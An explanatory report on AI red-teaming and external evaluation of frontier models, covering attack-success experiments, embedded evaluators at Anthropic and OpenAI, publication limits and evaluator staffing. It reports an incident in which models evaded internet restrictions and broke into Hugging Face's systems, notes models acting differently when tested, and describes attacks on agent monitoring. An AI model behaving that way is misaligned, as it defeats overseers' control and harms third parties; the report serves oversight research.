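Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the instructions affect results. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions differed. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Only some instructions defined harm or gave examples. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises meant to test the same model for the same harm may therefore give testers quite different tasks.

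For the experiment, the researchers took five real sets of instructions that organizations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. An AI model rewrote each set for three areas of harm, with three levels of detail in each area. In the case of physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the intermediate one named loss of life, and the very specific one named instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3).

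The same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Another AI model judged whether each attack succeeded, and 20,812 results were usable. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Area of harm | Broad description | Intermediate | Very specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
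| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All three | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

Overall, attacks succeeded more often with very broad or very specific descriptions than with intermediate ones. But the advantage of very specific descriptions came entirely from one area, psychological harm. In the other two areas, attacks succeeded less often as the description became more detailed.

An attacker told to cause any physical harm can choose an easier target than one told to obtain a recipe for a particular poison. On one heavily protected model, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9 percent with the broad description and about 5 percent with either of the more detailed ones. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better search, because a developer worried about poisons would learn more from the specific description.

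Other features of the instructions seemed to matter. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. When the instructions defined harm, attacks succeeded 15.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent when they didn't. Attacks also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. The researchers did not assign these features at random, though. Every version of an original text kept its examples and definitions, so the comparison is between a few texts that also differed in other ways.

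A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. A 17 percent success rate would rise to about 20 percent with the first change and about 21 percent with the second. The level of detail, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in results. Adding the area of harm, the original text and the target model raised this to about 10 percent.

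Since all the attackers were AI models, the experiment doesn't show whether people or instructions matter more. A stronger AI attacker produced similar patterns, but a human might respond differently. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may make an AI attacker's requests more likely to trigger a refusal. A human expert might ignore the definition and pursue something the organizers had left out. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the briefs and give each one to both employees and outsiders.

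The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded within an area the researchers had chosen, not how many kinds of harm the attackers thought of. It does support the researchers' advice to publish the instructions with the results. If a report lists few harms in some area, readers need to know whether anyone looked there.

### What people and automated attackers each find

Many developers now use AI or other software to generate attacks, so searching for known harms takes much less effort. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a public website where people try to get past the protections on AI systems. Users who automated at least part of their work solved a challenge 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand. On some challenges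 that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times as fast when they succeeded.

The comparison doesn't fully separate humans from machines, because 187 of the 347 cases counted as automated also involved manual work. Users who automated everything succeeded 76.9 percent of the time, and those who mixed methods succeeded 63.1 percent of the time. People who know how to automate an attack are probably more skilled already. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the automated group was bound to include the most persistent users. The researchers all work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site. Each challenge also had a fixed goal, so users couldn't earn credit for noticing a different kind of problem.

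*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human and automated attacks are difficult to compare. Open contests attract many beginners, who lower the average human result. Automated attempts also cost much less than human ones, so success per attempt is a poor guide to which method is better value.

People and software seem to miss different things. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), automated methods find effective inputs that look unnatural and rarely occur to people, while people have invented strategies that automated tools did not produce on their own. That favors using both, for the same reason that a code checker and a tester made a better pair in the railway experiment. The paper also cites evidence that the strongest AI attackers already matched experienced human red teamers. AI models have improved a lot since these studies appeared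 in spring 2025, so automation's lead in searching for known harms has probably grown.

Gaikwad accepts that automation is better at searching a fixed threat model, but argues that an attacker working from a fixed list can't notice that an entry is missing. Gaikwad draws on the history of cryptography, where academics spent years testing the mathematics behind codes. In 1993 the computer scientist Ross Anderson studied fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited badly built systems and human procedures. Later in the 1990s, other researchers described attacks on the physical devices that carry out the calculations. Decades of better automated code-breaking had not revealed these new kinds of threat.

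Gaikwad credits these discoveries to people from outside the original community. But two of the main papers on physical attacks appeared at the field's own conferences, so the researchers can't have been complete outsiders. The discoveries may have depended more on different knowledge than on a different employer. An AI model can also do more than work through a fixed list, because someone can ask it which threats the list leaves out. Neither Gaikwad nor Mulla and colleagues tested that. Gaikwad suggests scoring evaluations separately on how well they search a list and how quickly they add new kinds of harm to it, which would make such a test possible.

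Another of Gaikwad's examples shows that finding a gap doesn't always lead to a fix. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, are less accurate on dark skin, partly because manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. Researchers had documented the problem by 2005, but a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

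### How findings get lost inside companies

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before release. By then, correcting a basic flaw could mean rebuilding part of the product and delaying the launch.

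Two interviewees worked for firms that test other companies' systems. One recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss had hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other had helped show that attackers could interrupt the main functions of a weather prediction system. The managers were interested at first because they thought fake disaster reports might attract attention on social media. They later became furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

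These testers faced pressure even though they had a different employer. A testing firm wants to keep its clients, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did, but the interviews don't establish that this was the boss's motive.

A narrow brief can also waste an outsider's knowledge. A government project recruited an outside expert in risk and crisis management, then gave the expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords to test whether the AI system would repeat them. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored a different set of keywords, and their meetings covered only those words. An engineer at an online shopping company said the firm aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, since regulators would probably punish only the worst.

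The interviews offer some support for hiring outsiders. A university researcher observed that internal testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs from the same angle and become less creative. But outside expertise also has limits. A company developing a therapy chatbot invited psychologists to help guide its training, but they were not familiar with how generative AI works. Sound psychological questionnaires often left users confused or dissatisfied when an AI administered them.

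Red teamers often had little standing in their organizations. One government project had six junior testers facing seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such people may be well placed to notice something unfamiliar, but they have little power to make a senior engineer fix it.

These are personal accounts from a small group in one country, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Ren and colleagues could not count how many findings managers ignored. They recommend involving red teamers throughout development, when changes are cheaper, and studying the people who will use the product. Starting earlier would help managers act on findings, but would also give outside testers more time to pick up the developers' assumptions.

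## How access and publication rights limit outside AI evaluators

Outside testers see only what the developer shows them, however early they start. A tester given only a finished chatbot can discover that it gives false legal advice, but not that the company fails to monitor the AI agents its own engineers use. The developer also usually has a say in what testers may publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI opened more of their internal work to third-party evaluators but kept considerable control over the evaluators' reports. Most of the evidence so far concerns the terms of this access, and the few findings are mainly weaknesses in defenses against threats the companies already knew about.

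### What each level of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers. If they test the model before release, or test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, they can find dangerous abilities that safeguards would hide from ordinary users. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This can help them tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused.

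Grey-box access also shows evaluators some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing it, but one who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. White-box access gives evaluators the whole model and lets them train it further, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not.

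Evaluators also need information and time. If they can read the developer's own test results and methods, they may notice something the developer never tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators probably rely mostly on tests they have already built, which look for threats they already know.

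Even complete access to a model doesn't show outside evaluators how a company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside developers, with access equivalent to an employee's.

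| Access | What evaluators may see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use after release | Failures that any user could encounter | Abilities behind the safeguards, and any danger before release |
| Black-box access before release | Dangerous abilities, especially in versions without safeguards | Rare answers, and behavior the model avoids during tests |
| Grey-box access | Answers too rare to appear in a few hundred attempts | Abilities that emerge only with further training |
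| White-box access | Those abilities, and activity inside the model that its answers don't reveal | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Embedded access | Gaps in monitoring and permissions, and misbehavior by the company's own AI agents | Whatever the host withholds |

An embedded evaluator doesn't automatically get everything in the rows above. A company might let the evaluator interview its engineers but not examine the model's internal workings.

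Access also determines how much evaluators must take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At the highest, they examine the whole company and can rule out serious deception by it. As of January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible.

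### What evaluators have found from inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

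That is a good result for one person in three weeks, and testing a released model could not have produced it. But Anthropic was monitoring its agents because it already knew they might misbehave, so the vulnerabilities were new routes around an existing defense, not a new kind of threat. Nobody compared the result with what another Anthropic employee might have found in the same time.

The second embedded assessment followed an incident during internal testing at OpenAI, when the company's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behavior and spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that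 they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument for evaluating models earlier, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have foreseen the attack, because METR and Redwood Research arrived after it had happened and knew what to look for.

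Charnock and colleagues hope that embedded evaluators will eventually uncover "unknown unknowns". For now, they recommend that evaluators examine at least three areas: how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. These are practical places to start, but the leading developers already recognize all three as concerns.

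### Two promises of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that these evaluators report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and assess how models are trained as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too.

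Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received equipment and office space from Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. The update also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

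OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, it announced four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table lists their assignments, taken from the assessors' own announcements and from OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

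| Assessor | Assignment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Using a model's internal workings to monitor and correct its training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
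| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff do not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read selected tests and many records of earlier ones. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will learn about some of the gaps.

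Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

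These limits matter because a company's employees may already have noticed a threat that the company left off its list. OpenAI's employees, for example, had noticed sycophancy, but no release test covered it. An outside evaluator with access to their discussions might have asked why, even without unusual insight into AI.

OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is right that the pilot doesn't fulfill Altman's promise, though it is reasonable to start with one.

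### Who chooses what to assess

OpenAI has long given outside evaluators more freedom over methods than over subjects. In *strengthening safety with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI calls this work open-ended because outside teams use their own methods, but each assessment concerns a particular ability or risk. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

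Outside evaluators who are assigned a fixed area can still find problems the organization didn't expect. METR's assignment includes failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's comes closest to an inspection of a threat model, because Transluce can examine which behaviors OpenAI's tests leave out. But both assignments concern how models behave, mostly during training and testing, so they give evaluators little reason to ask whether people will rely on a chatbot's false legal advice in court.

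*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what they publish. It also argues that laws and evaluators concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect the harms that occur when schools, employers or hospitals use AI. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators in AI companies will make this narrow focus seem normal. Although they work for evaluation organizations and might benefit from a wider market, their point about coverage stands, because an evaluator inside an AI company can study the company's agents much more easily than how its customers use AI.

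Brundage and colleagues propose a broader scope for audits that includes misuse, unintended behavior, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Many of the same people could work on these audits, but they would also need to collect evidence outside the developer's offices.

### What evaluators may publish

On November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could reveal whether its findings depended significantly on the removed evidence.

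The right to disclose redactions prevents a company from making a report look better supported than it is. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone with different assumptions might have chosen another one, or noticed a threat that METR overlooked.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in the same set of publications. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Close contact with Anthropic evidently did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome judgment. But Anthropic already had a threshold for this threat, so we can't infer much from the disagreement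 about whether METR notices kinds of threat that Anthropic doesn't.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

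Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedded access adds the most for these models because the public can't test them, and the attack on Hugging Face came from internal models. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, which gives OpenAI a chance to correct its threat model. But another developer with the same gap in its threat model might never hear of it.

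Companies have good reasons for some of these limits. Evaluators may learn about weaknesses that criminals could exploit or discoveries that competitors would like to copy. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design even from just the probabilities it assigns to words. Evaluators who work with several companies, as METR now does with Anthropic and OpenAI, might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise evaluators and answer their questions.

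These reasons don't justify hiding an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a narrow right to redact, detailed reports at least every three months, and a clear statement of whether the missing material affects the conclusions. METR had the last of these protections at Anthropic, but Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information was far from narrow. Company control over publication also predates embedded work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared internal models and other private information, then approved which non-public details METR could disclose.

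### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

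According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It's unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company can have a legitimate complaint about confidential information even when the employee was trying to improve safety.

The dismissals may affect other employees whichever account is correct. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may decide to tell an evaluator nothing. Such caution would be understandable, since most of the named whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud reported that speaking up hurt them at work. Clear written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would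 protect confidential information better than leaving employees to guess.

### What governments require

So far, developers have accepted most of this scrutiny voluntarily. But the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to ensure that qualified, independent outsiders test their models and to give those outsiders "appropriate" access. The code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information could meet the lowest of its standards. An evaluator with only this access and information might find a dangerous ability in the model but would have little chance of finding a gap in the company's monitoring.

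Illinois passed a stricter law, SB 315, in 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Starting in 2028, they must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. This should help expose broken promises, but an auditor might pass a company that follows its framework even if the framework omits an important threat.

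California's September 2026 law, SB 813, will require organizations that want to act as independent verifiers to show the state that they have the expertise, independence and methods to evaluate AI. The law doesn't require developers to hire them.

Federal commitments have much earlier deadlines. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntarily committing to measures that include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The hiring deadline will increase the number of outsiders,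 but it doesn't ensure that they see internal systems or look for threats the companies have missed.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law. A legal requirement could make evaluators less dependent on their host companies if it also gave them access that the companies could not withdraw.

### Seeing more and depending more

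An embedded evaluator needs the host's cooperation every day. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, pays for the computing, supplies the devices and workspace, and decides on requests for more access. Evaluators who hope to return have a reason to stay on good terms with the host even if they are unpaid. Studies of factory inspections and pollution audits found that familiarity and payment by the client reduced the number of problems auditors reported, though none of those studies involved AI evaluators.

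Deeper access can still be worth this risk. Suppose a company's threat model omits eight threats, of which three are visible from outside and five only from inside. An evaluator with ordinary access has a 40 percent chance of noticing each visible threat, and so adds an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 threats to the model. An embedded evaluator with the same chance of noticing each of the eight adds 8 × 0.4 = 3.2. If months of working with employees halve that chance to 20 percent, the embedded evaluator still adds 1.6. The embedded evaluator adds fewer threats than the ordinary one only if the chance falls below 15 percent.

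This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the company acts on every finding. It also treats all threats alike, although familiarity may most impair the search for threats visible from outside. A person who spends the day among engineers may stop asking how the product looks to someone who has never heard of its safeguards. An embedded evaluator whose chance of finding each threat has fallen to 20 percent finds, on average, only 0.6 of the three threats visible from outside, half as many as the evaluator with ordinary access.

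Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A bank can't expel a government supervisor for writing a report it dislikes. For now, METR can tell the public about a problem, subject to redactions, but it can't force Anthropic to fix it.

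### A small field with a shared background

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to count as independent, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from Constellation, a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that accountants generally could not audit people they had dated or lived with.

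The field is small, and its papers share contributors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has eight authors, four of whom also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, along with six people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those three organizations make up most of OpenAI's first group of assessors. The papers' proposals for better access may well be sound, but some of the people making them would be among the first to use that access.

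Many people in AI safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its supporters took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did, and its donors paid for much of the early research. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its largest donors, was also an early investor in Anthropic. METR grew out of a research center founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI.

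Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. Evaluators and developers who have read the same arguments and worked in the same places may expect the same dangers, such as a model that secretly resists control, and pay less attention to others. In the miss-probability formulas, the covariance between them would be positive. Their social ties make this plausible but don't show how large the covariance is. People who share a movement or an office can still disagree sharply, and someone who shares neither may have the same blind spots.

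The evaluators respond partly by disclosing their ties and the conditions of their work. METR published the disclosure that Gyges quotes, and its willingness to contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold counts in its favor. Transluce publishes a policy on its independence and acknowledges that embedded work can't replace other forms of public oversight. There is also a practical reason to use people from this field, since someone who has never studied how a model might fake good behavior during a test could easily accept a misleading result. Anthropic's requirements include such expertise and holding no shares in the company.

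Safeguards such as editorial control do more to keep evaluators from hiding what they find than to keep them from missing something. Editorial control protects the conclusions METR has reached, but it doesn't help when nobody at METR or Anthropic thought to ask the relevant question. Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, its blind spots could go uncorrected at two of the leading developers.

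Anthropic's other choices widen the range of backgrounds somewhat. SecureBio specializes in biological risks, and Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has been attacked by another company's AI agents. Accenture's consultants probably have fewer ties to the AI safety community than METR's staff do. But Accenture is also building an evaluation business in partnership with Anthropic, so it may bring a different background but have closer commercial ties to the company.

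## How to staff an AI evaluation team

Evaluators who have worked in the same places as a developer's staff may miss the same threats, but someone with a different background won't necessarily find them. A manager with money for one more evaluator should hire the candidate who would find the most threats that the current team misses, even if another candidate is a better tester overall.

### Three candidates for one job

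In an invented example, an AI product faces ten kinds of threat, all equally likely to cause harm. One employee tests it. The employee has a 20 percent chance of missing each of eight threats and always misses the other two, which arise when people rely on the product for legal advice. On average, the employee misses 36 percent of the threats:

(8 × 0.2 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.36

Three people apply to join. The first is another insider with the same strengths and weaknesses as the employee. The second is a lawyer from outside who has a 50 percent chance of missing each threat, including the two about legal advice. The third is a security consultant, also from outside, who has a 30 percent chance of missing each of the first eight threats but shares the employee's blind spot. The figures for pairs assume that the two people search separately.

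| New hire | Share missed alone | Calculation for the pair | Share missed by the pair | Threats added on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another insider | 36% | (8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 2 × 1 × 1) / 10 | 23.2% | 1.28 |
| Lawyer | 50% | (8 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 × 0.5) / 10 | 18% | 1.80 |
| Security consultant | 44% | (8 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 2 × 1 × 1) / 10 | 24.8% | 1.12 |

The lawyer is the best person to hire, despite being the weakest tester of the three. The consultant is a better tester than the lawyer when each works alone, but adds less to the team than another insider would. Even a hundred insiders would miss the two legal threats, which make up 20 percent of the total.

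The lawyer could miss up to about 64 percent of the threats and still be the right choice. But the result depends heavily on the size of the blind spot. If the employee always missed one threat out of ten instead of two, another insider would leave 13.6 percent undiscovered and the lawyer 14 percent. Another insider would also be the better choice if the employee always missed two threats but they were much less likely to cause harm than the others. The manager therefore has to judge how much danger comes from threats the team always misses, which the team itself is worst placed to know.

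### Two lists of threats

A manager can start by listing what the current evaluators have studied and worked on, and which problems they have missed. User complaints and incidents at other companies are good places to find those problems. A new perspective helps only with threats that nobody noticed, not with ones the staff already knew about, such as sycophancy at OpenAI.

Managers should base the job description on these gaps. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the best mix of professions, education, genders, ages, locations and languages among red teamers may differ from one AI model to another. That list is a useful reminder, but a manager needs a more specific description of the gap, such as "nobody here has seen how people without lawyers prepare for court". If no single organization has all the necessary knowledge, evaluators can subcontract some of the work or form a consortium, as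 Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

A short trial can give the manager a rough idea of which failures a candidate is likely to miss. The manager gives candidates an old version of the product and sees which of its known failures they find, paying most attention to the ones the existing team missed. Obscure failures make a better test because candidates may have read about the famous ones. The trial can't test whether candidates would find a kind of failure that nobody has discovered yet.

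Once hired, the outsiders should write their own list of threats before they see the insiders' list, because people who have just read a list of threats will probably think of variations on it. The company should tell them what the product does and who will use it, and let them try it, but withhold its risk categories and test results. Several outsiders should each write a list alone before they compare lists. The argument for listing threats independently comes from the mathematics of separate searches, and a trial with real threat lists would be better evidence.

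OpenAI generally lets its own teams set the first priorities, which helps direct outside red teamers to likely problems. A company could get much of the benefit of both this guidance and the outsiders' independent judgment by waiting a week before sharing its priorities.

Insiders also need a written list of the threats they already see, so that it can be compared with what outside hires find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Writing a first list may reveal as much to those organizations as hiring someone from outside.

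After the insiders and outsiders have finished their lists of threats, each outsider should work with an insider who can arrange access, explain records and correct misunderstandings about the product. The outsider should still choose what to investigate. The two groups then sort the threats into those on both lists and those on only one. Agreement doesn't mean the lists are complete. The outsiders add coverage when threats that only they listed turn out to be real.

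Finally, the company should record what it did with each threat and why. In this invented record, the lawyer from the earlier example has joined the team.

| Threat | Who listed it | Decision | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email make the chatbot leak data | Both | Already in the threat model | The team tests for it before each release | At each release |
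| A user relies on false legal advice in court | Lawyer | Added | Six of 40 trial answers cited laws that don't exist | After the engineers change how it answers legal questions |
| The chatbot works out a user's address from a photo | Lawyer | Rejected | The chatbot doesn't accept photos | If the company adds photo uploads |

Rejected threats are worth keeping on record because changes to the product may make them real. After a few years, the manager could also use the record to count how many rejected threats later caused harm and how many accepted ones were imaginary. The manager could then compare what different hires had contributed, which is very hard to do from memory.

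OpenAI asks its red teamers to report findings in a set format, which usually includes the conversation, a category, a risk level and the reasons for that level. The format makes it easier to turn a finding into a repeatable test. It should also have a place for findings that fit no category, since a tester who has to choose one may record a new kind of threat as an old one.

Someone without a stake in the release date should make the final decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies get a chance to correct factual errors in an audit but have no undue influence over its conclusions. The same division would work here. An engineer can point out that the chatbot doesn't accept photos, but shouldn't reject a threat because dealing with it would delay the launch.

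### The European rule for testing banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, usually called DORA, has an unusually precise rule for combining inside and outside testers. It requires important financial firms to let a red team attack their working systems at least every three years. The rule for choosing the testers has three main parts:

- A firm that uses its own testers must hire outside ones "every three tests". Austria's financial regulator takes this to mean every third test, according to FMA's *DORA*, its nonbinding guidance.
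- Banks that the law classes as significant, which are mostly the largest, must always use outside testers.
- Whoever carries out the attack, an outside company must supply the threat intelligence, which describes the likely attackers and how they might strike.

A firm that tests every three years and uses its own staff whenever it can will face an outside red team once every nine years, unless its regulator asks for more frequent tests. The firm needs the regulator's approval to use its own testers.

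Financial firms in the Netherlands began hiring outside red teams under a testing program in 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a research institute. The European Central Bank (ECB) then wrote a version for the whole European Union, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018). Under the framework, authorities recognized a test only if outsiders both supplied the threat intelligence and carried out the attack. The ECB reasoned that outsiders bring a "fresh and independent perspective", which people used to a firm's systems, staff and procedures may find hard to offer. It added that outsiders may also have more resources and more up-to-date skills.

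While the EU was drafting DORA, Deutsche Börse Group (2021), which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, wanted the law to let firms carry out the tests themselves. EESC's *Digital operational resilience*, from a committee that advises EU lawmakers, warned against forcing firms to use the limited number of outside testers. The final law allows internal testers so that firms can use resources they already have. Its preamble lists the occasional use of outside testers as a condition but doesn't explain why using them for every third test is enough.

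The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) classifies a team that includes both insiders and outsiders as internal. A firm therefore can't meet its obligation to use external testers by adding one consultant to its own team, but it also has less reason to use mixed teams. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group's technology company for at least the previous 12 months, so a new employee, who may have the freshest view of anyone on the staff, has to wait a year to join the team.

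The rule about threat intelligence probably affects coverage more than the rule about testers does. The outside company proposes scenarios for how particular attackers might strike, and the firm's test leader chooses at least three. At most one may describe a possible future threat instead of a known one. This keeps the tests realistic but leaves little room for untried attacks, so the tests mostly reveal weaknesses in defenses against known kinds of attacker.

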